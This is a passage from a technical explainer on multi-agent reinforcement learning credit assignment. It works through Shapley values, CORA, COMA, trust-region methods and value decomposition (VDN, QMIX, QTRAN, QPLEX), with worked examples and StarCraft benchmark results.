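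Exact Shapley values require evaluating G for each of the $2^n$ coalitions, which means 1,024 evaluations for ten agents and about a million for twenty, while a difference reward takes one extra evaluation per agent. Algorithms can sample coalitions instead, but Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that the results then no longer satisfy some of the Shapley axioms, such as symmetry. Researchers have applied both methods to teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent and compares the outcomes, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values.

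Whether the Shapley value misleads a learner depends on what the agents outside a coalition do. The redundant rover got credit for teams in which B was absent, and those teams never form. If the outside agents follow their current policies instead of being absent, each term of the Shapley sum averages to the ordinary advantage of agent i's action. The expected policy gradient is then the same as with the team reward.

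### The core

The core is another standard answer from cooperative game theory to the question of how to divide the total. A division is in the core if every coalition receives at least what it could earn by itself, so that no group has a reason to break away. In the rover example the core is empty, because A could earn 10 alone, B 10 and C 4, but there are only 14 points to divide. If the condition is relaxed so that every coalition may fall short by up to ε, the smallest workable ε is 5. The only division it allows is 5, 5 and 4, the same as the Shapley value.

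*Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to advantages. Its method, CORA, computes the advantage of a coalition's actions when all other agents follow the current policy. It then divides the joint advantage among the agents so that the members of each coalition together receive at least that coalition's advantage minus ε. It tries to keep ε small and the shares fairly even.

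Suppose two agents try new actions together and the joint advantage is −5. The advantage would have been +5 if only agent 1 had tried its new action, and −5 if only agent 2 had. A shared advantage penalises both agents by 5. CORA can instead give agent 1 a credit of +2.5 and agent 2 a credit of −7.5, so that agent 1 keeps trying its promising action.

The Shapley value gives the same division in that example, so the core's benefit shows only in a larger team. In a three-agent example from the same paper, the joint advantage is −2, but agents 2 and 3 would have achieved +5 as a pair. CORA's core constraints protect promising subgroups like this one, and one division they allow is −4, 1 and 1, which encourages the pair. The Shapley value averages over all orders and gives about −1.83, 0.17 and −0.33, so the pair receives slightly less than zero in total.

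CORA, which Ji and colleagues present partly as a remedy for relative overgeneralisation, does not prevent the problem in the climbing game, at least from a random start. Applying its rule to all nine cells gives agent A's first action an average credit of about −2.7 and its third action about +6.4, compared with −2.9 and +7.1 for the shared advantage. The first updates would still lead away from the payoff of 11, because a coalition's advantage also depends on what the partner currently does.

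CORA did better than two standard methods with shared advantages on five StarCraft combat maps and on all but one of a set of simulated robot-control tasks. However, it has to evaluate many coalitions. Ji and colleagues proved that the number of sampled coalitions needed to satisfy nearly all the constraints grows only linearly with team size, but most of their experiments used about half of all coalitions, a number that doubles with every added agent. In a test with five agents, sampling 10 of 30 coalitions still gave competitive results. Because the critic could overestimate a coalition's value and so give it too much credit, CORA trains two critics and uses the lower estimate.

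### Subgroups and dependence graphs

Other recent methods avoid going through coalitions by working out which agents matter to each other. Zhao and Xie give the example of a warehouse where agent A carries a fridge with B and C and also wears a backpack, while D does nothing. A's reward for the backpack depends on A alone, but its reward for the fridge also depends on B and C. Their method, MACA, therefore mixes three baselines for each agent. One averages over the agent's own actions, one over all agents' actions, and one over the actions of the agent and those most closely tied to it. The critic chooses those related agents by its attention weights, which measure how strongly it relates one agent's observations to another's. All three baselines average over the agent's own action, so none biases the gradient.

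Zhao and Xie compared MACA with MAPPO, a widely used method that gives all agents the same advantage, on StarCraft battles. On three ten-against-ten tasks with randomised armies, MACA won between 63% and 76% of games and MAPPO between 40% and 53%. Little of this gap comes from MACA's more elaborate critic. On one task, the full method won 76% of games. It won 56% with the same critic but only the baseline over everybody's actions, 53% without the baseline for closely tied agents, and almost none with only the baseline over the agent's own actions. With exact values and plain policy gradients, all these variants would have the same expected update, so the differences must come from noise, errors in the critic, or the way the training algorithm limits the size of its updates.

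Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, use the time an agent's influence takes to reach other agents to decide which rewards it learns from. Their method requires a team reward that is the sum of individual rewards. An agent that learned only from its own reward would ignore how it helped or harmed others, but learning from the full sum is noisy. They draw a graph with an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first can affect the second's next state. If agent j's action needs at least three steps to reach agent i, agent i's rewards before that point can only add noise to j's update, so the method drops them. If the graph is correct, dropping these rewards doesn't change the expected gradient.

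The reduction in samples depends on how closely the agents interact. If they never affect each other, Le and Ta's bound on the number of samples is lower than the standard bound by a factor of N, the number of agents. If every agent immediately affects every other, the bound is no lower. When the graph is unknown, the method estimates it by checking whether a change in agent i's state makes agent j's last action easier to predict.

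On six food-gathering tasks, learners with an estimated graph had an average normalised score of 0.89, compared with 0.66 for individual rewards and 0.68 for the team reward. With MAPPO, the corresponding scores were 0.85, 0.58 and 0.77. A hand-made graph that connected nearby agents did about as well as the estimated one. On a simplified version of the StarCraft battles, the estimated graph brought no improvement. The method assumes that an agent can tell from its own local state which others can affect it, and it largely ignores the influence of other agents' positions, as opposed to their actions. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) instead works out which parts of the state each agent's actions can change and assigns credit for progress on those parts.

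## COMA: a counterfactual critic for separate policies

Computing a difference reward requires an estimate of what the team would have scored if one agent had acted differently. A simulator that can return to any earlier state can provide this, but neither the strategy game StarCraft nor the real world can be rewound that way. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, which uses a learned critic instead. COMA became an influential early example of centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE). It trains one critic on information about the whole battle, and a policy for each unit that uses only what that unit has observed. The critic is no longer needed after training.

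The critic estimates Q(s, **a**), the return the team can expect if it takes the joint action **a** in state s and then follows its current policies. COMA uses it to compute a separate advantage for each agent:

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s,(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big).$$

The subtracted term is the average value of agent i's possible actions, weighted by how likely its policy is to choose each one, with its teammates' actions held fixed. COMA therefore doesn't need a default action, which is often hard to choose well.

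Suppose a unit can join its teammate's attack, shoot at another enemy or retreat. The teammate fires half the time. The other half, it wastes its turn and the team loses 6 points, whatever the unit does.

| Unit's action | Probability | Q if teammate fires | Q if teammate wastes its turn | COMA advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the attack | 0.5 | 12 | 6 | +2.8 |
| Shoot at another enemy | 0.3 | 8 | 2 | −1.2 |
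| Retreat | 0.2 | 4 | −2 | −5.2 |

If the teammate fires, the baseline is 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 9.2, so joining the attack has an advantage of 12 − 9.2 = 2.8. If the teammate wastes its turn, every value and the baseline fall by 6, so the advantages don't change. An ordinary shared advantage instead subtracts the state value, which is 6.2. It gives the unit −0.2 for joining the attack when its teammate wastes a turn, and +1.8 for shooting at the wrong enemy when its teammate fires. Over many rounds, the shared advantages average out to the numbers in the last column, while COMA gives those numbers in every round.

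### Why the expected gradient stays the same

COMA's baseline depends on what the teammates did, so it is less obviously harmless than a state value. Call it $b(s,\mathbf{a}_{-i})$. For a given state, set of histories and choice of teammates' actions, its average contribution to agent i's gradient is

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; b(s,\mathbf{a}_{-i}) = b(s,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\,\nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b(s,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\,\nabla 1 = 0 .$$

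Since this is zero in every case, its average is also zero. The proof can move b outside the sum because the agents choose simultaneously and separately, so the teammates' actions carry no information about agent i's action beyond what the histories contain. If a teammate could respond to agent i's action within the same step, the baseline would depend on that action and could bias the gradient.

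The remaining term is the ordinary policy gradient for the whole team. Foerster and colleagues conclude that COMA converges to a local optimum under the usual conditions for actor-critic methods, including that the critic has a suitable form and learns faster than the policies. Like difference rewards, COMA therefore doesn't remove the trap in the climbing game.

### What the critic has to learn

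COMA's critic takes as input the state, the unit's own observation and identity number, and the teammates' actions. It has one output for each of that unit's actions, because one output per joint action would make the network impractically large. A single pass through the network gives all the action values in the formula, and the algorithm can process all the units as one batch.

However, each step of experience includes only one action per unit, so the critic has to estimate the values of the unit's other actions from similar situations. If it overestimates every action by the same amount, the error cancels, but an error in the difference between two actions does not. In the example above, suppose the critic estimates the value of shooting at another enemy as 13 instead of 8. The baseline rises to 10.7, and the worse action gets an advantage of +2.3, compared with +1.3 for joining the attack.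 In a large team, one unit's choice may change the return only slightly, so a critic can predict returns accurately overall and still assign credit badly.

Foerster and colleagues gave COMA's critic the true state when it was available and the agents' histories otherwise. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, explains that a critic given only the state can be wrong when agents have partial information. In the two-door problem Dec-Tiger, the state is just the tiger's position. Listening at the doors doesn't move the tiger, so a state-only critic assigns no benefit to listening, although the agents need the information. By Amato's account, they would learn to open a door without listening first. A critic that takes both the state and the histories avoids this bias.

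### The StarCraft experiment

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small battles against equal teams controlled by the game's built-in AI. The teams consisted of three marines, five marines, five wraiths (a type of aircraft), or two dragoons and three zealots. Each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. At every step, all units received the same reward, which was the damage they had inflicted minus half the damage they had taken. They also got 10 points for each kill, and 200 points plus their remaining health for winning.

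The restricted view made the task much harder. A hand-written rule that had units advance and concentrate their fire won 98% of the five-marine battles with a full view and 66% with the restricted one. The table gives win percentages under the restricted view, with the learned methods averaged over 35 training runs.

| Method | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | Dragoons and zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
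| Hand-written rule | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |
| Local critics, better of two versions | 56 | 63 | 57 | 27 |
| Central critic, state values only | 83 | 67 | 65 | 36 |
| Central critic, action values and shared baseline | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |

The last two rows differ only in the baseline, so they are the fairest test of COMA's credit assignment. COMA's win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on every map except the one with wraiths. On three of the four maps, replacing local critics with a central one made a bigger difference than the counterfactual baseline did, although later StarCraft results raise doubts about how much central critics help.

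COMA did worse than the hand-written rule on the mixed map. Its best run there won 65% of battles, while the best published central controller, which saw the whole map and had more powerful commands, won 90%. Foerster and colleagues also tried simpler critics that might suit larger teams, but found that the main obstacle to scaling up was coordinating the agents' exploration.

### How COMA fared later

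*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that QMIX learned faster than COMA and reached better results on a standard set of StarCraft battles. *SMIX(λ)* (2019) reports that COMA learned quickly when both sides had the same number of identical units, but failed on maps with mixed or unequal teams.

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine methods on 25 tasks, and COMA was among the weakest. Another of the nine, MAA2C, uses a central critic that estimates only state values, like the one COMA had beaten in 2017, but it scored higher than COMA on all 19 tasks that weren't matrix games. On seven food-gathering tasks with a maximum score of 1, MAA2C scored between 0.87 and 1, and COMA between 0.08 and 0.61. In a small warehouse with four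 robots, MAA2C scored 32.5 and COMA 1.2.

Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's counterfactual advantage was very noisy, even though it is meant to reduce noise. One likely reason is that COMA relies more on its critic than MAA2C does. MAA2C estimates one value per situation and takes the rest of its signal from rewards the team received. COMA compares the estimated values of individual actions, most of which the agent did not just take. In the warehouse, robots earn a reward only after a complete delivery, so the critic gets little data on how those actions differ. Papoudakis and colleagues similarly suggest that critics that take in everyone's observations and actions need more frequent rewards.

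The same benchmark included the climbing game, repeated for 25 rounds. The best possible total is 275, and settling for the payoff of 7 each round gives 175. Four other actor-critic methods, including MAA2C, scored exactly 175. COMA averaged 185, so its better credit for individual actions did not reliably lead the agents to the best joint action. The reported spread is consistent with one run out of five reaching 275, three reaching 175 and one reaching 125. Independent Q-learning averaged 195.

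*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) again placed COMA near the bottom. COMA scored at most 0.03 on seven harder food-gathering tasks. It did better on a task with frequent rewards, in which agents had to spread out over several landmarks. There it beat MAA2C with four and five agents but not with eight. The benchmark used default settings for COMA, so tuning might have improved its results somewhat.

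### When agents have different rewards

COMA can use a single critic because all agents share the same return. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) introduced MADDPG, which trains a separate critic for each agent. Each critic receives all the agents' actions during training but predicts only its own agent's return, so the agents can have different or even opposing rewards. Training shifts each policy towards actions its critic predicts will give a higher return. This helps an agent learn how others affect its reward, but doesn't train it to account for its effect on their rewards. Researchers now rarely use MADDPG itself. Papoudakis and colleagues found in their benchmark that COMA was the only method that did worse than MADDPG on most tasks. They attributed MADDPG's results to a workaround for discrete actions, because the method was designed for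 continuous ones.

### Judging each agent after the ones before it

COMA judges each agent while holding all its teammates' actions fixed, so the agents' advantages generally don't add up to the team's. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a different comparison that does add up. Put the agents in any order. Let $Q^{1:m}$ be the expected return when the first m agents take their chosen actions and the rest follow their current policies. With no actions chosen, this is V(s), and with all of them chosen, it is Q(s, **a**). Agent m's advantage, given the choices before it, is

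$$A^m(s,a_1,\dots,a_m) = Q^{1:m}(s,a_1,\dots,a_m) - Q^{1:m-1}(s,a_1,\dots,a_{m-1}).$$

If we add these up, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{n} A^m = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - V(s).$$

This is the multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma. It holds for any shared reward, however the agents interact.

Take the cell (a2, b1) of the climbing game, which pays 6. Random play averages −3.44, so the team's advantage is 9.44.

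| Comparison | Agent A | Agent B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | +7.11 | +2.33 | 9.44 |
| B first, then A | +11.67 | −2.22 | 9.44 |
| COMA | +11.67 | +2.33 | 14.00 |

The order changes how the credit is divided but not the total. An agent's share in one particular order therefore does not measure how much it deserves. The lemma is mainly useful for showing how agents can update safely.

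Kuba and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a game whose reward is the product of two numbers, one from each agent. The agents draw their numbers from bell curves centred on −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. The first agent would gain by raising its centre, because its partner's is positive, and the second would gain by lowering its own, because its partner's is negative. The limit on policy changes lets each centre move by up to 1. If both agents take the full step at once, the centres become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.5625. If the second agent instead updates after the first, its partner's centre is already 0.75, so it raises its own to 1.25 and the expected reward rises to about 0.94.

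This is consistent with the earlier result that separate gradient learners take the same steps as a central one. If both agents moved their centres by less than 0.5, the reward would rise in this game too. The problem arises when both agents take large steps at once, because each bases its step on a partner policy that is about to change.

### The guarantee of steady improvement

A trust region method limits how far a policy can move in one update, because estimates made under the old policy become unreliable as the new one moves away from it. Kuba and colleagues combine this idea with their lemma. The agents update one at a time in random order, and each takes account of the new policies of those before it. For the new joint policy $\bar\pi$, they prove

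$$J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{n} \left[ L_m - C\, D_m \right].$$

Here $L_m$ is agent m's expected advantage given its predecessors' new policies, in the states that the old joint policy visits. $D_m$ is the largest change in the agent's action probabilities in any state, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The constant C sets the penalty for change. An agent's bracketed term is zero if it keeps its old policy, so the term's maximum is at least zero. If each agent picks the policy that maximizes its term, the return therefore never falls from one round of updates to the next.

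The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that every policy gives each action at least some small minimum probability. The algorithm must also have the exact advantage of every joint action in every state, and find each agent's best update. If every order of agents has a fixed chance of being chosen, the policies approach Nash equilibria. These equilibria need not be good. In the climbing game, agents could stop at the payoff of 7 and the guarantee would still hold.

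The penalty is also too strict for practical use. C is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage, or about 39,600 times when γ is 0.99. Kuba and colleagues' two practical algorithms relax the penalty. HATRPO limits the average change in a policy instead of penalising the largest one, and HAPPO uses clipping to remove the incentive for large changes in an action's probability. Both estimate advantages from samples, so the full guarantee doesn't apply to either.

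Methods that update agents one at a time reuse the same episodes for every agent. For each update, they multiply the team's advantage by how much more or less likely the earlier agents have become to take their recorded actions. This can amplify errors in large teams. If nine earlier agents have each made their action 20% more likely, the team's advantage is multiplied by about 5.2 for the tenth agent's update.

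On three StarCraft maps, HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO all reached a 100% win rate, so the results didn't show which was better. On simulated robots whose body parts acted as separate agents, HATRPO and HAPPO beat MAPPO and MADDPG, and their lead grew with the number of agents. HATRPO, which stays closer to the theory, usually did better than HAPPO. But the MAPPO agents shared one policy network, while each HATRPO and HAPPO agent had its own, so the order of updates may not explain the whole difference.

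HAPPO was less consistent in the 2025 comparison. It beat MAPPO on two of three warehouse tasks (24.1 against 17.1 and 9.7 against 4.1) but scored zero on six of the seven food-gathering tasks. It also took 1.5 to 4 times as long to train. HAPPO was the only method in that comparison whose agents didn't share a network, which could explain some of its successes and failures.

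## QMIX: splitting the team's value between agents

COMA uses action values only to evaluate separate policies, whereas Q-learning agents act on the values directly. In a team, however, even a perfect table of joint action values isn't enough for an agent to choose its action, because it can't see its partners' observations or choose their actions. Searching the whole table also takes a lot of computation when the team is large.

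Value decomposition gives each agent its own values, $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, which depend only on its local history and action. It also combines them into a joint value, $Q_{tot}$, for training. When every agent picks its own best action, the result should be the team's best joint action:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big).$$

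Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) named this the individual-global-max condition in *QTRAN*. It helps during training as well as when the agents act, because every Q-learning update needs the value of the best next joint action. If the condition holds, five agents with ten actions each can find that joint action by comparing 50 individual values instead of 100,000 joint ones.

With partial information, the condition can be impossible to meet. Suppose agent 1 has to go left or right, but only agent 2 can see which way is correct. The best joint action depends on agent 2's observation and $Q_1$ does not, so $Q_1$ will favor the wrong action in one of the two cases. If every agent sees the full state, suitable values always exist, because we can pick a best joint action in each state and give each agent a value of 1 for its part in it and 0 for its other actions. Learning such values from a team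 reward is harder.

### VDN: adding the values

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simplest version, VDN. Its joint value is the sum $Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, which is largest when every term is largest, so the condition holds automatically. No agent has its own reward, so the algorithm learns the individual values by fitting their sum to the team's returns.

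Sunehag and colleagues wanted VDN to avoid the "lazy agent" problem they had seen in central learners. For example, if one of two soccer players has become the better scorer, the team does worse whenever the other one shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. In two-player maze tasks where each agent saw only a small area around itself, VDN did better than both central and independent learners.

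Adding values also reduces the noise that a shared reward causes. In the earlier example of 100 agents that each add +1 or −1, VDN learns to estimate all 100 contributions. As the estimates improve, the sum accounts for what the other agents did, and the remaining error comes from the agent's own estimate. If the contributions do add up, VDN therefore has the same effect as a difference reward, but it learns each agent's contribution by regression instead of calculating it.

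When the team's value isn't a sum of the agents' separate values, VDN can misjudge how much a good joint action is worth. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) show this in *QMIX* with a two-step game. Agent 1 chooses which of two games the pair will play. The first game always pays 7. The second pays 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best additive fit to these three payoffs gives 6.5, 2.5 and −1.5, and VDN's trained values were close to this. VDN's agents would both choose B in the second game, but they never enter it because 6.5 is less than the 7 they get from the first. QMIX learned the payoffs almost exactly and earned 8.

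### QMIX: a mixing network with non-negative weights

QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, which takes the agents' values as input and outputs the team's value, $Q_{tot}$. Other networks, called hypernetworks, compute its weights from the full state, so an agent's value can count for a lot in one situation and little in another. QMIX takes the absolute value of each weight to keep it non-negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's.

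Rashid and colleagues did not feed the state directly into the mixing network because a rise in any state feature could then only raise the team's value, but a rise in a feature such as the enemy's health should be able to lower it. The hypernetworks can use the state in any way. The biases in the mixing network, which are constants added to the weighted sums, may also be negative.

A training step works as follows. For simplicity, the numbers assume two agents and a mixing network with a single layer.

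1. The algorithm draws a stored step from past episodes, with the agents' histories, their actions, the full state, the team reward and what came next.
2. Each agent's network outputs a value for the action it took, say $Q_1 = 3$ and $Q_2 = 2$.
3. The hypernetworks read the state and output weights of 2 and 0.5 and a bias of 1. The prediction is therefore $Q_{tot} = 2 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 8$.
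4. Slightly older copies of the networks estimate the next step. Each agent picks its best next action, and mixing those values gives 10. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target is $y = 1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$.
5. The algorithm changes all the networks to reduce the squared error, $(10 - 8)^2$.

For the parameters $\theta_i$ of agent i's network, the direction of the change is

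$$-\nabla_{\theta_i}\,(y - Q_{tot})^2 = 2\,(y - Q_{tot})\;\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\;\nabla_{\theta_i} Q_i .$$

The middle factor determines how much credit each agent gets. Here it is 2 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2, so the update pushes agent 1's value up four times as strongly as agent 2's. In VDN, the factor is always 1.

Since no factor is negative, a better-than-expected result never lowers the value of any action the agents took, even one that hurt the team. QMIX can detect a harmful action only over many samples, through the tendency of combinations that include it to do worse than predicted.

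After training, QMIX discards the mixing network and the hypernetworks, and each agent chooses actions using its own value estimates. Even during training, the mixing network needs only one number from each agent and sends one gradient back to each. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that this could suit agents with limited communication.

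### Why non-negative mixing is enough, but not necessary

Each layer of the mixing network adds up its inputs with non-negative weights and passes the result through an increasing function. A chain of such layers never decreases when an input rises, so for a given state s we can write $Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1,\dots,Q_n)$, where $f_s$ is non-decreasing in every argument. Let $a_i^*$ be agent i's own best action and take any other joint action. If the agents switch to their best actions one at a time, no switch can lower the result:

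$$f_s\big(Q_1(a_1), Q_2(a_2),\dots\big) \le f_s\big(Q_1(a_1^*), Q_2(a_2),\dots\big) \le \dots \le f_s\big(Q_1(a_1^*),\dots,Q_n(a_n^*)\big).$$

The agents' separate choices therefore maximise $Q_{tot}$. If a weight is zero, other joint actions may tie with theirs, but none can be better.

A game from Son and colleagues shows that the condition can hold without this kind of mixing. Two agents each choose A, B or C.

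| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If each agent gives A a value of 1 and the other actions 0, both choose A and reach the best cell, so the condition holds for this table. But no monotonic mixing, meaning one that never decreases in any agent's value, can reproduce the payoffs, because agent 1's best action depends on what agent 2 does at the same moment. If agent 1 values A at least as highly as B, the mix must give (A, B) at least as high a value as (B, B), but their payoffs are −12 and 0. If agent 1 values B at least as highly as A, the mix must give (B, A) at least as high a value as (A, A), but their payoffs are −12 and 8.

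### What VDN and QMIX choose in this game

Son and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX on this game for 20,000 steps with completely random exploration. VDN's agents settled on (C, B) and QMIX's on (B, C). Both joint actions have a payoff of 0. The table compares the game's payoffs with the values QMIX learned and with the best possible fits when all nine cells have equal weight.

| | Payoff | Best additive fit | Learned by QMIX | Best monotonic fit |
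|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.2 | −8.1 | 8 |
| Only one chooses A | −12 | −4.9 | −8.1 | −6 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total squared error | | 455 | 320 | 288 |

The best additive fit ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff against a random partner. VDN therefore shows the same relative overgeneralisation as independent learners, and in the climbing game this fit would lead the agents to a payoff of 5.

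QMIX fails for a different reason. The best monotonic fit gets eight of the nine cells wrong, but it values (A, A) correctly and selects it. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses this game as an example where the best monotonic fit selects the wrong joint action, but the fit shown in the paper has a squared error of 400, so a better monotonic fit exists.

QMIX missed the best fit because training got stuck. To reach that fit, training would have to reverse agent 1's ranking of A and B, which means passing through a point where the two actions have equal values. At that point, the mixing network must make the same predictions for both rows, so the squared error is at least 200 for the first column and 72 for each of the others, or 344 in total. Training got stuck at an error of 320, so small steps that only reduce the error can't pass through that point to reach the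 best fit, which has an error of 288.

In other games, even the best monotonic fit selects a suboptimal joint action. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) changes the payoffs of (B, B) and (C, C) from 0 to 6. The best monotonic fit that selects (A, A) then has an error of 486, but a fit that ranks A last for both agents has an error of 344. A perfect optimiser would therefore select a joint action that pays 6 instead of the one that pays 8. In the experiment, VDN and QMIX both missed the best joint action, while QTRAN, weighted QMIX and QPLEX found it.

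A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the reward. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) used a similar game that pays 12 for the best cell. When they reduced the penalty from −12 to −0.5, QMIX chose correctly. This is an option only if the penalty is there to guide learning, because agents trained with a reduced penalty would not learn the true size of any real damage it stands for.

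### Three ways round the limit

**QTRAN** learns an unrestricted joint value, $Q_{jt}$, alongside the individual values. It doesn't require the individual values to add up to the joint value everywhere. With full information, their sum must equal $Q_{jt}$ at the joint action the agents would choose and must be at least as high as $Q_{jt}$ everywhere else. Write $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ for the agents' own choices. Then for any joint action $\mathbf{a}$,

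$$Q_{jt}(\mathbf{a}) \le \sum_i Q_i(a_i) \le \sum_i Q_i(\bar a_i) = Q_{jt}(\bar{\mathbf{a}}),$$

so the agents' choices are the best ones. With partial information, QTRAN adds a learned correction that doesn't depend on the actions. In the three-by-three game, the individual values for (A, A) summed to 8.00, and those for (A, B) summed to 6.13. The second sum is far above the true payoff of −12, but this does no harm because it is still below 8.

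QTRAN enforces these requirements only through penalties in its training objective, so the trained networks may violate them. Son and colleagues found the inequality too loose to guide learning well and proposed a stricter variant. They tested both versions on a task in which predators receive a reward of 1 for catching prey together and a penalty if one tries alone. With four predators and the two larger penalties, agents trained with VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. Under the largest penalty, the basic version of QTRAN also never reached a positive score, but the stricter variant kept improving. On 17 StarCraft maps, Wang and colleagues found that QTRAN performed worst of the methods they compared.

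**Weighted QMIX** keeps the monotonic mixing network but gives some errors more weight than others. Rashid and colleagues point out that, with full information, a monotonic function can always have its highest value at an optimal joint action, even if it can't represent all the values correctly. In the idealised version, the squared error for the best joint action has a weight of 1, and the errors for all other joint actions have a smaller weight, α. They prove that if α is small enough, the monotonic function that minimises the weighted error always has its highest value at the best joint action.

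The harder game illustrates the proof. If the best fit didn't select (A, A), it would value (A, A) at 6 or less, because it correctly values at least one of the joint actions it ranks highest, and no other joint action has a reward above 6. Its error would then be at least $(8-6)^2 = 4$. But a fit that selects (A, A) can have an error of 486α, which is below 4 if α is less than about 0.008.

In practice, the algorithm doesn't know which joint action is best. One version gives full weight to any joint action whose value the mixing network underestimates, much as hysteretic Q-learning learns faster from better-than-expected outcomes. Both practical versions need a second, unrestricted network to estimate joint values, and very small weights can slow learning badly. In a predator-prey task with eight agents and a penalty of 2 for trying to capture prey alone, weighted QMIX learned faster than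 QTRAN, while QMIX and QPLEX failed. But on the StarCraft map Corridor, weighted QMIX did worse than plain QMIX with extra exploration. Changing the second network's architecture improved weighted QMIX's results there considerably, so that network was part of the problem.

**QPLEX** satisfies the condition by construction and can represent every joint value function that allows it. It measures each agent's advantage, $A_i$, from that agent's best action, so $A_i$ is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. The joint value is

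$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = V_{tot}(\mathbf{h}) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,A_i(\mathbf{h},a_i), \qquad \lambda_i > 0 .$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ may depend on the whole joint action, which QMIX's weights cannot. This lets them reproduce the table for Son and colleagues' game exactly. Let $V_{tot}$ be 8 and let each agent's advantage be 0 for A and −1 for B and C. When only one agent chooses B or C, a weight of 20 on its advantage gives 8 − 20 = −12. When both do, a weight of 4 on each advantage gives 8 − 4 − 4 = 0.

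QPLEX needs a more complicated network, which has to learn a weight for each agent and joint action. Hu and colleagues counted about 476,000 parameters in the original QPLEX mixing network on one map, against 41,000 for QMIX. Wang and colleagues found that larger versions learned faster on the matrix game, but they used a small one for StarCraft because complex networks were harder to train efficiently. QPLEX's failure in the eight-agent predator-prey task shows that a network may fail to learn a function it could represent.

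### The StarCraft results and how much came from tuning

Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX in 2018 on six StarCraft II battles between equal armies, which ranged from three marines per side to nine units of three types. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy at medium difficulty. The learning agents could see further than they could shoot, unlike those in the earlier COMA experiment. The researchers trained each method 20 times per map, regularly pausing to play 20 test battles without exploration.

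The baseline was a simple rule that used a full view of the map and had each unit attack the nearest enemy until that enemy died. This rule won 95% of battles between teams of eight marines, but only 45% and 70% on the two largest maps with mixed units. VDN beat independent Q-learning on all six maps and matched QMIX with eight marines, but it did worse than the simple rule on the two largest mixed maps. QMIX did best overall, and its lead was greatest on those two maps. Its agents learned to use their close-range zealots to keep enemy zealots away from their long-range stalkers.

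Rashid and colleagues also removed parts of QMIX to see which ones mattered. On two mixed maps, QMIX needed both the full state and non-linear mixing to do well. Without access to the state, it did about as well as VDN or slightly better.

Later methods reported higher win rates than QMIX, but their implementations also differed in other ways. Wang and colleagues, for instance, reported that QPLEX's median win rate was at least 10 percentage points higher than that of its competitors, averaged over 17 maps. Hu and colleagues examined such differences and first tuned QMIX separately for each map, without changing its mixing rule. These are the best median win rates on four maps that the StarCraft benchmark classes as super hard:

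| Map | QMIX before tuning | QMIX after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 93% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 93% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 100% |

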